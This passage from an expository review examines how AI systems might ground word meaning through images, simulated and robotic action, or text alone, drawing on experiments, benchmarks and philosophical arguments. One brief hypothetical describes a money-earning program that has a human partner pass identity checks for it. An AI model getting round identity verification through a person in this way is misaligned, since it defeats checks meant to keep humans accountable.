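Models like LLaVA contain layers of attention heads, which move information from one position in a sequence to another. Wu and colleagues looked for what they call aggregate heads, which carry information about an object in the scene to the position where the model is about to produce the object's name. The scene took different forms across experiments, and only some of them involved anything like perception.

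| Words to predict | What served as the scene |
| --- | --- |
| Talk between parents and children | Written notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother" |
| Conversations about photographs | Written captions |
| Conversations about photographs | Embeddings of image patches from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text |
| Text from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained with captions |

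In the experiment with written notes, the word "book" in a note and the word "book" in speech had different codes, so the model had to learn to connect them. It did, but it was linking one symbol to another, as the learner does in Harnad's dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can count as a study of how symbols connect to each other.

In a 12-layer network trained on these notes, the aggregate heads were mostly in layers 7 and 8. The researchers switched them off and measured surprisal, −log *P*, which rises as the model assigns the right word a lower probability. After 20,000 training steps, switching off about seven aggregate heads raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves a word's probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. Switching off gather heads, which collect information at the scene word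 in earlier layers, did not make the model's predictions worse.

The experiment with DINOv2 is better evidence about grounding because the scene consisted of image patches and the encoder had never been trained on words. At the end of training, switching off about 13 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87. The effect was smaller than with the notes, but it still appeared when the model linked an image to a word.

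How often words and scenes occur together explains part of the result. Early in training, the gains were closely related to how often a word and its counterpart in the scene had occurred together, but that relationship later weakened while the gains kept growing. The network's design also mattered. In the experiment with notes, an LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has processed into one running summary, learned which words and scenes occurred together but barely used the scene to predict words.

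The evidence from LLaVA is weaker. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the same pattern, but they did not switch them off to test their effect. CLIP's embeddings also contain information learned from captions, so some of the link between image and word exists before the language model receives the image.

A network can carry forward the colour of a purple banana from an image and still answer "yellow". Xie and Alanwar cite Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who found that networks encode the image correctly but go wrong when they weigh it against prior knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues traced prior knowledge's override of the image to a few attention heads in late layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues, however, found that prior knowledge dominates in early layers and the image in later ones. The balance may depend on the model and the question, so even when an attention head passes on information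 from the image, the answer may not reflect it.

### Comparing the models with children

A model can use the image and still have poor basic visual skills. *BabyVision* tests these skills with 388 questions of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and finding two identical shapes. It excludes images that require much reading or cultural knowledge, so that language helps as little as possible.

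In January 2026 the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On counting blocks, no model scored above 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes. In one puzzle, the player has to follow lines from pieces of rubbish to the right bins, and Gemini switched to the wrong line at a crossing. The test's makers think such errors occur because the models turn shapes into something like verbal descriptions, which lose the exact curves.

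The comparison with children is based on much less evidence. Eighty children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered only 20 of the questions. On those questions, Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds.

*LEVANTE-bench*, from June 2026, has far more data from children. Tan and colleagues used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks: vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mental rotation. In the rotation task, the child or model has to decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third, when the other is its mirror image.

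The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but all of them were close to chance on mental rotation. Even the commercial models did not score highly on visual patterns. Children and models also had difficulty with different questions. On one test, children struggled with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture.

Tan and colleagues also compared the wrong answers. If *d*ₖ is the share of children who choose picture *k* and *m*ₖ is the share of the model's attempts that choose it, the mismatch is

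*D* = Σₖ *d*ₖ log(*d*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

The mismatch is 0 when the model and the children split their choices identically. Suppose 80% of children choose the dog for "dog" and 20% choose the wolf. A model that splits its choices the same way scores 0, while one that always chooses the dog has a large mismatch because it never makes the children's mistake. On mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models best matched the errors of less able children, who were often younger. A weaker model may therefore imitate a young child better than a strong one does.

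Small changes to the test can affect scores as much as the choice of model. One small model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% depending on the prompt. The main experiment also limited each commercial model to 2,048 tokens per answer, which may have cut some reasoning short.

Both sets of results are now out of date for the strongest models. The commercial models in *LEVANTE-bench* were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have improved a great deal on at least one spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, while Gemini 3 Flash is near the bottom of the ranking.

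They still make many mistakes on other images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images, and models can run code and use tools to inspect them. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting an image at length. The gap between the best models and six-year-olds has probably narrowed since January, but neither the floor-plan test nor *VIALS-AA* can show by how much, because neither directly measures mental rotation or the skills in *BabyVision*.

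## Learning words by acting, in simulation and in robots

Some words are easier to learn for someone who can move. Captioned photographs can teach a model what a dog looks like, but they don't show what happens when someone pushes a ball towards it. If two boxes look identical but one is empty, lifting them shows which one is "heavy". People "push" things with a hand, a foot or a hip, and these different movements have a similar effect on the object. A dog "behind" the sofa is "in front of" it for anyone who walks round to the other side.

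Acting also exposes a learner's mistakes. A child who brings a shoe when asked for the ball will soon be corrected, while a network that learns from recordings never acts on its guesses. A learner that can move also has some control over what it sees next. If it has only seen the dog on a leash, it could take the leash off to see the dog without it. Researchers have studied these advantages largely in simulation, where a learner can fail millions of times without breaking anything.

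### An agent rewarded for choosing the right object

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent at DeepMind to follow written instructions in a computer-generated world. At each step, the agent received a picture of 84 by 84 coloured dots and chose a movement. The basic task worked like this:

1. The agent starts in a room at equal distances from two objects and receives one word, such as "striped", that fits only one of them.
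2. It walks to an object and selects it. The right object earns 1 point and the wrong one −1.
3. A new round starts after the choice, or after 300 steps without one.

The instructions used 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, and relative sizes and shades. Training adjusts the agent's network to raise the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

*R* = Σₜ λᵗ *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.99, choosing the right object after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and choosing it after 200 steps is worth 0.13, so the agent does best by finding it quickly.

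The agent learned nothing from this reward alone, even after millions of rounds. An agent that chooses at random averages zero points, and one score at the end of a round gives little indication of which movements or parts of the picture mattered. The researchers therefore added four training tasks. In one, the agent had to predict its next view from its current view and its own movement, which gave it more than 21,000 numbers to check at every step. In another, it had to predict the words of the instruction from what it saw. The other two concerned rewards, and the agent learned fastest with all four. Predicting an instruction from a view is similar to learning from captions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its vocabulary the agent learned by acting.

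The agent learned to see and move before it learned words, and it needed thousands of rounds before it showed any sign of knowing one. Hermann and colleagues compared agents that were learning the same 20 shape names, including "cow", "pig" and "zebra". An agent that already knew only "ball" and "TV" learned them notably faster than one that started from nothing. Much of the early training had therefore gone into steering and telling objects from walls. Learning also sped up as the vocabulary grew. Frank's language models, which didn't have to learn to steer first, showed no such acceleration.

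The researchers trained an agent on single words and about 90% of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, such as "blue ladder", then tested it on the remaining pairs. Both objects in each test came from those untrained pairs, so the agent couldn't find the answer by ruling out a familiar one. It still understood the new pairs. A second agent, which never received a colour or shape word on its own, also understood them, and after fewer rounds. The agent also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but did less well with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours.

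Agents had to learn harder instructions in stages. An agent that started in a two-room layout could not learn to "pick the red object next to the green object". It could learn to do so after first learning the task in a single room, and this success also meant that it had learned to use word order.

### A simulated robot rewarded for surprises

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) builds robots that develop language and movement together. In an earlier study, the group trained a robot arm on sentences paired with matching movements. The arm succeeded on 57% of the verb-noun combinations it hadn't been trained on when the vocabulary had three verbs and three nouns, and on 71% when it had five verbs and eight nouns. According to Asian Scientist's *Study Reveals Key To AI-Language Learning In Robots*, the robot generalised poorly when the researchers removed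 its visual attention and working memory.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in July 2026), Tinker, Doya and Tani let a simulated robot explore for itself. The robot had two wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a camera with a resolution of only 16 by 16 pixels. Each command combined one of six verbs or verb phrases with one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left magenta dumbbell". The researchers used 60 of the 180 possible sentences for training and the other 120 for testing.

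In each trial, the robot had up to 30 steps to carry out a command in an arena with two objects. A second voice named any goal the robot achieved, even if it wasn't the one in the command. For example, if the command was "push left red cone" and the robot pushed the cone right, the voice said "push right red cone", which turned the failure into a correct example of another sentence.

The robot learned to choose movements that raised the sum of three quantities:

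*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) + *r* + *H*

The reward for carrying out the command is *r*, and *H* measures how random the movements are. The first term is the curiosity reward, which measures how far new sensations change the network's estimate of the state of the world, from *p* before them to *q* after them. In a simplified case, the network gives a pole a 90% chance of standing firm when the arm hits it. If the pole falls and the estimate drops to 10%, the curiosity reward is 1.76. If the pole stands and the estimate rises to 95%, the reward is 0.02. The part of the network that predicts sensations learns to make these changes smaller, so knocking over the same pole earns a smaller reward each time.

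| Curiosity reward | Rounds of training | Success on untrained sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60,000 | 41% |
| None | 120,000 | 80.8% |
| For all senses and the feedback voice | 60,000 | 85.1% |

OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that the curious robots reached what looked like genuine understanding in half the time. The table supports the factor of two, but also shows that robots without curiosity could learn if they trained for longer. Curiosity helped most with pushing, because the robot has to find the right object, reach it and push it in the right direction (OIST, *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity*, 2026). Halfway through training, the curious robots often knocked things over, although this wasn't part of any command.

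Vocabulary size had an even larger effect. When Tinker and colleagues cut the number of possible sentences from 180 to 48 and again trained on a third of them, success on untrained sentences fell to 29%. They suggest that the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the number of words, which rises slowly, rather than with the number of combinations. Part of the effect may simply come from repetition. Each shape word appeared in about 12 training sentences with the full vocabulary and about five with the small one, so the full vocabulary gave the robot more chances to separate the word from those around it.

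The researchers also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward only for approaching the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots got these exceptions right at first, then did worse as they learned the general pattern, and later recovered. Children show a similar dip when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. By the end, the robots got the exceptions right 51% of the time on average, with individual averages ranging from 5% to 90%.

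This took 60,000 rounds for 17 words and phrases in a fixed order. The 85.1% measures how well the robot recombines words it has already practised, not how fast it could learn a new one. The robot also could not ask its tutor questions.

### From a web-trained model to a robot's movements

A household robot needs a much larger vocabulary, and practising every word from scratch would take too long. Most general-purpose robot systems now start from a model that has already learned words from the web. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to Google's RT-2, from July 2023, a language model with vision that Google trained to produce robot movements directly. Such systems are called vision-language-action models. The usual recipe has four steps:

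1. Start from a vision-language model, which already links "dog" to pictures of dogs.
2. Collect recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering by remote control, and label each one with an instruction.
3. Train the model to produce the recorded movements from the camera picture and the instruction.
4. Train it further on the particular robot and tasks.

One way to produce movements is to divide the range of each joint into small steps and give every step a code, so that the model can write a movement as it would write a word. Another is flow matching, which turns random numbers into a smooth movement. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement **a** with random noise **ε**:

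**x** = (1 − *s*)**ε** + *s***a**

Here *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network receives the mixture, the value of *s*, the picture and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction **a** − **ε**. If the right movement is 4 cm and the noise is −2 cm, the direction is 6 cm. When the robot is working, the network starts from noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps to produce a movement.

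Meituan-Robotics-0, a system for tabletop work from the Chinese company Meituan, uses both methods in turn, learning coded movements first and then continuous ones, before practising in real settings. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the system trained on 147 million vision-language samples and 15,060 hours of robot movements from 12 kinds of robot.

Training a model on robot recordings can damage its earlier knowledge of language. 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a small model that lost its ability to understand and produce text when its developers trained it further on robot movements alone. It then succeeded on 10.7% of trials in a test with altered scenes. When the developers mixed vision-language data into the same training, the model kept its language ability and succeeded on 69.4%.

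The American company Physical Intelligence gives its models more varied instructions. In its paper *π0.7* (2026), the training labels describe single steps as well as whole tasks, rate how fast and how well the robot worked, and sometimes include a picture of the intended result. Because the ratings identify clumsy recordings, the company can train on them without teaching the model to be clumsy.

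In one demonstration, someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no recordings. The robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then use those spoken instructions to train a second model to give similar ones. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from another laboratory. The robot therefore had a little relevant experience, but it had to combine that experience with what the model had learned from the web. The company ran the demonstration itself, and one appliance is a small sample.

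### When the robot ignores the instruction

A robot can do what someone asks while ignoring the words. Suppose every training recording made in one living room shows a robot carrying a ball to a dog. In that room, the trained robot will carry the ball to the dog when someone says "bring the ball to the dog". It may do the same when someone says "bring the ball to the cat", and only this second instruction reveals that it is ignoring the words.

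Xie and Alanwar ran this kind of test in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In one part of LIBERO, the same scene allows ten tasks, so only the words identify the right one. In another, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task. The researchers kept each scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible there, with gibberish, or with nothing.

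| Model | Swapped instruction followed, only words identify the task | Swapped instruction followed, layout identifies it | Success with unreadable instruction, only words identify the task | Success with unreadable instruction, layout identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0% | 10–13% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 7–12% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT followed nearly every swapped instruction in the first kind of scene and none in the second, where it almost always did the usual task. When a single version of the model was trained on both kinds of scene, it still followed 98% of swapped instructions in the first and 0% in the second. So the model could use words, but did so only where training had made them necessary. In scenes where the layout identified the task, π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, followed the new instruction on 28% of trials,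 did the usual task on 30% and completed neither on 42%.

A high score on LIBERO's standard tasks doesn't show that a model follows instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 97.1% of these tasks with instructions and 69.1% without any. When given new instructions for familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT carried out 0.4% of them and π0.5 carried out 13.2%. Both models usually did the task they had already learned for that scene.

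A low score on a new task could also mean that the robot understood the words but lacked the skill. Fang and colleagues therefore recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction. It did so 4.7% of the time for OpenVLA-OFT and 30.8% for π0.5. In another test, they removed the object that the robot usually handled in each scene. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the arm away from the right one.

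### What the training data has to contain

Robot recordings teach this shortcut because people often film only one or a few tasks in each scene. The information that an instruction *L* adds about the right action *A*, for someone who can already see the scene *O*, can never exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene:

*I*(*L*; *A* | *O*) ≤ *H*(*L* | *O*)

If a scene comes with ten equally likely instructions, the uncertainty about which one was given is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the uncertainty is zero. A network can then fit the training data perfectly while ignoring the words, and using them would not lower its loss.

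Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed a set of robot tasks, *RoboFollow*, to prevent this. Each training scene allows several tasks that require clearly different movements, so the robot can't identify the right one from the picture alone. For the living room, this would mean recording the robot taking the ball to the dog, the ball to the cat and a shoe to the dog, with everything starting in the same place. More recordings of it taking the ball to the dog wouldn't help, even from many different living rooms.

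Training data doesn't fully determine which clue a network uses. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA again on scenes where the words identified the task, but they also painted a square in the corner of every training picture, in a different colour for each task. The network could have relied on the square and ignored the words, but when the two disagreed, it followed the words on 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the network never learned to use the square because it could already use the words well enough. Starting from a model that handles language well may therefore help keep a network from relying on other clues, but it did not stop OpenVLA-OFT from relying on the layouts, which its vision encoder already represented.

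Fang and colleagues tried to correct trained robots without new recordings. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

**a** = **a**(without) + ω[**a**(with) − **a**(without)]

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left without an instruction and 6 cm left with one, although the correct object is on the right. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. With ω at 3, the correction triples that shift, so the arm moves 2 cm right. The correction raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the movement without words. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, as one would expect if instructions hardly changed its movements before the correction.

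### Does a learner need a body?

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a machine can be intelligent without a presence in physical space. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. Language models show that prediction doesn't require grounding. Having goals and learning from experience require some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which has to come from outside the symbols. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes. Ma and Narayanan think a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this. Their example is a program that has to earn money on the internet. It sells small pieces of software, compares how much each kind of work earns, and asks a human partner to pass identity checks.

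Supporters of embodied cognition hold that intelligence depends on coping with the real world. The two sides partly agree, since Ma and Narayanan also require interaction. They present *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, as a middle position, which holds that understanding language requires a body but that the body can be virtual. The simulated robots are some evidence for that position. Tinker's robot learned to respond correctly to "push left", although people had to write the physics of its simulated world.

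Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends largely on their definition of intelligence. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That may be right, but it leaves open what their program would understand by "heavy". The program can delete a file and find it gone, so its actions connect "file" and "delete" to the things they refer to. Nothing similar connects "heavy" to the weight of a suitcase. Interaction can ground words only for things the learner can affect or perceive, and a human partner who carries the suitcase doesn't pass on what it feels like.

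Acting seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a word like "dog". CVCL learned to link nouns to objects from video recorded from a child's point of view, without moving anything. OpenVLA-OFT moves objects skilfully but can still ignore their names. Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, which has no language model at its core. It learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, and then picked up and placed objects with 65% to 80% success.

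The case for acting is stronger for "push" and "heavy", but the experiments so far support it only indirectly. Neither Hermann's vocabulary nor Tinker's included "heavy". Both groups also let their learners choose every movement, so their results don't separate the benefit of choosing a movement from the benefit of seeing and feeling its effects. A second robot that received the same sights, touches and sentences without controlling the arm might have learned "push" almost as well.

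## Arguments over whether text alone can give words meaning

Unlike a robot that handles real or simulated objects, a language model trained only on text receives nothing but words, much like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. Such models can still write sensibly about dogs. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the word "dog" in those sentences refers to dogs or whether only the reader gives it that meaning.

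### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case against text-only meaning with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

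1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, and that usually concerns something outside language.
2. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, and so does a text-only model.
3. Nobody can work out intentions from form alone, without some way to guess at them and test the guesses.
4. So neither the octopus nor the model can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Without that prediction, the argument depends more on the intuition that the messages would still mean nothing.

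The best reply targets the third premise. What people write depends partly on how the world is. "Leash" turns up near "dog" because dogs wear leashes, and stories tend to give events in the order they happened. The form of a large body of text therefore contains a good deal of information about the world, and a learner can recover some of it. This weakens the claim that form reveals nothing about meaning, though it doesn't prove that the octopus means anything by "coconut".

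*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues more narrowly, from intentions. Many expressions have several possible interpretations, so something about the speaker must determine which one is correct. "There's a bat in the attic" may be about an animal or sports equipment. The paper argues that language models lack the intentions needed to determine this, so their outputs have no meaning. One can reply that something in the model does determine it. A model's embedding of "bat" changes with the surrounding words, and this affects whether the next sentence mentions wings or baseball. It is harder to say whether such a state counts as an intention, and the paper's argument needs a reason why it doesn't.

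### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad has made his own position more specific since 1990. He now distinguishes two ways to ground a word:

1. A learner grounds a word directly by learning, through trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of thing.
2. It can ground other words indirectly, through definitions, but only if it has already grounded the words in those definitions.
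3. A text-only model can't do anything with dogs or any other referent, so it has grounded no word directly.
4. So it can't ground any word indirectly either.

A learner may have to ground only a small number of words directly. Harnad cites research on dictionaries which suggests that about 1,000 words, among those children learn earliest, could be enough to define all the others. Someone who reads about okapis in an encyclopedia relies on other people's knowledge, but already has grounded words such as "neck" and "stripe". A language model has no grounded words, and Harnad says it is "cheating" because it matches patterns in an enormous quantity of text that grounded people wrote. He accepts that a grounded reader can still learn what an okapi is from a model, as from a dictionary, since only the reader's words have to be grounded.

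Harnad's standard for a machine is a robot whose abilities to talk and to act are both indistinguishable from a person's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking "dog" to a picture or a movement only links one internal representation to another, which doesn't explain how the second one is about the world. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the arm movement for throwing a stick, but it would have learned only from recordings, just as a language model learns only from text.

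Harnad could accept this, because the network can't act. But the same problem arises for his robot. Something has to make its internal state about dogs rather than about patterns in its own sensors. Harnad answers that the robot learned by succeeding and failing with real dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a similar answer, but they think a text-only model can also have a suitable history of success and failure.

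### What word statistics leave out

Lake and Murphy, in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, start from what people do with words. Someone who shouts "Mind the dog!" has seen the dog, believes the listener hasn't, and wants to prevent a fall. A word's meaning therefore has to connect with perception, beliefs and goals. According to Xie and Alanwar, Lake and Murphy accept that models of word statistics can approximate people's judgments of which words are similar, but argue that the models leave out these connections. Lake and Murphy conclude that such models don't capture what words mean to people.

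This is a strong argument against treating a list of similar words as a full account of meaning, but a weaker argument that a model's words have no meaning. People can use words without some of these connections, as people born blind do when they talk competently about colour. Text also describes many goals, beliefs and appearances, so a model can learn about goals and beliefs it doesn't have and appearances it hasn't perceived.

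Xie and Alanwar take a middle position. They compare a language to a community's shared codebook, in which each word points to an entry. Text contains the words and the relations between them, so a model can learn from it which entries are alike and how they combine. The senses fill in the entries, so a model without them has to infer what belongs under "dog" from the neighbouring entries.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

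Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that those relations are a large part of meaning. Their first premise is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. This fits Quine's example of "bachelor", and also "unicorn", which has no referent. Their second premise is that a language model's internal states are also related to each other, and that training on text can make these relations resemble the ones between human concepts. They conclude that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, even for words like "dog" that do have referents.

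Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, and coherence can't show which of them fits our world. For example, text can teach a model that "left" and "right" are opposites, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart sits slightly to the left. People in a mirror image of our world could have written exactly the same sentences, so the model can't learn from them which side is left. A child can learn this when someone taps one of her hands and names the side.

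"Dog" may be easier, because few other things would fit its pattern of relations. Xie and Alanwar describe Søgaard's argument that models can probably learn reference itself from raw text, because the deeper patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and between text and images. If so, the right match between words and things might be the only good one. But the pattern has to be distinctive enough to rule out other matches, and a perfect mirror image is a case where it isn't.

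A second difficulty is that people's concepts of the same thing differ. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. If a concept's role is its meaning, these people don't mean quite the same thing by "penguin". A defender can answer that roles only have to be similar. That seems right, but then the argument provides no sharp line between a model that means "dog" and one that doesn't.

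### Inheriting a referent from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen rely on a different tradition, in which reference depends on a word's history. Xie and Alanwar summarise two of its main ideas. The philosopher Saul Kripke described how someone first gives a thing its name and a chain of speakers then passes the name on. Hilary Putnam added that a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly, because other members of the community can tell them apart. Applied to language models, the argument is roughly this:

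1. A word can refer to something because of its history in a community.
2. A speaker can inherit that reference without having met the referent or being able to recognise it.
3. The text that models learn from consists of words with such histories.
4. So a model's lack of contact with dogs need not stop its word "dog" from referring to them.

If ants happened to trace the letters "dog" in the sand, the marks would have no such history and would not refer to anything. The history also helps with the mirror problem, because the people who wrote "left" lived in this world and so meant this world's left, even if nothing in the text shows which side that is.

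The second premise is the main weakness, because inheriting a word may require more than copying it. A photocopy of a letter about a dog is still about the dog, but nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anything. Kripke thought that a speaker who takes over a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as before, and the octopus argument is meant to cast doubt on whether a model has such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument therefore better supports the claim that a model's sentences can be about dogs than the claim that anything inside the model is about them. In June 2026, Baggio and Murphy published what they call an internalist rejoinder, based on the view that meaning is in the speaker's mind.

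### Giving an internal state a job

In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.

A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Similarly, the model can carry information about dogs because dogs influence what people write, and that writing shapes the model. The chain is long, but most people's knowledge of enriched uranium also comes through a long chain of other people.

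Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because every effect carries some information about its cause. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and smoke without a fire is not a mistake. The second condition makes error possible, because something with a function can fail to perform it. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Some brain cells have the function of detecting edges for the same kind of reason. If one of them responds when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

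For a model, training would have to play the part of evolution. Learning to predict the next word looks like the wrong kind of training, because success depends only on text. But most chatbots then go through a further stage:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.
3. A second network learns to predict the rankings.
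4. Training adjusts the model to write answers that the second network scores highly.

Suppose many web pages repeat the myth that dogs see only in black and white, when they can also see blue and yellow. One internal state leads the model to repeat the myth, and another leads it to answer correctly. If the people ranking the answers check the facts, training strengthens the second state because it carries accurate information about dogs. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state then has the function of carrying that information. If the state later leads the model to say that dogs can't see blue, the model has made an error about dogs, not just written an unlikely sentence. The model can make many such errors and still refer to dogs, because the condition for reference concerns the state's function, not how often it succeeds.

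They argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough. People can describe any situation in many ways, so a model may predict their descriptions more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one of these states, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

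Othello is an unusually favourable example because the list of moves completely determines the board position, while no text could do the same for the state of a living dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have clear rules and outcomes that ordinary text lacks, and expect prediction alone to produce reference only in limited domains.

### Whose success does training reward?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, disputes the comparison between training a language model and evolution. Theories that explain representation by function became credible by accounting for animals without language, whose internal states helped them find food or escape danger. Training selects language models for producing adequate language. Cojocariu argues that the connection between their training history and the world therefore comes from the people who rate the answers.

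If raters believe the myth about dogs' eyesight, training strengthens the state that agrees with them and weakens the accurate one. So the state's function might be to produce answers that raters approve of, with accuracy as a frequent side effect. For most questions, raters approve of the accurate answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a state survived because it was accurate or because raters approved of the answers it produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is more convincing when raters check answers against evidence than when they go by what sounds right.

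Training a robot on the results of its own actions would avoid some of this difficulty, because a dropped ball ends up on the floor regardless of what a rater believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent vision-language-action models especially interesting because their training can preserve internal states that help produce a particular result in the world. They still hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot that only carries out its commands would not give the model's words new referents.

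In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) object more generally that even if a model's internal states track features of the world, this tracking depends on the grounding that people have already put into the text. The model gets "the fruits of grounding" without being able to ground anything itself. They don't think pictures solve the problem either, because photographs are also made by people and differ from continuous perception.

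Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this objection is about how a state got its meaning, not whether it has any. The case of enriched uranium supports them, since a word with borrowed reference still refers. But a text-only model borrows the reference of all its words, while people borrow only some, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this a substantial difference from the biological case. The difference disqualifies the model if reference needs a starting point in each learner, but not if a starting point somewhere in the community is enough.

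Other readers think the two conditions are too easy to meet. Commenting on the pair's 2026 summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also adjust the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller to guide successful behaviour. By the same reasoning, an oven thermostat might refer to temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't claim that an internal state with content amounts to understanding, consciousness or a mind. This makes their conclusion more plausible but less surprising.

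They also allow that a model's states may not match human concepts. A state that is active when a model writes "dog" could stand for a category that helps the model predict text or earn high ratings but only partly overlaps with dogs. The state would then still refer to something, but a reader who took the model's word "dog" to mean dogs would be slightly wrong.

### What a learner can get from assertions

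Two groups have tried to prove limits on what a machine can learn from text alone. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied assertions, which are pieces of text that indicate whether two expressions have the same value, such as a line in a computer program that checks whether 2 + 3 equals 5. They asked whether a learner could use assertions to emulate meaning, that is, to give two expressions the same internal representation exactly when they have the same value.

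A learner can represent the meanings of expressions from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner puts all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression that equals it. If "5" comes first, then "2 + 3", "1 + 4" and "10 / 2" are all represented by "5". The learner needs no outside knowledge of what any of them stand for.

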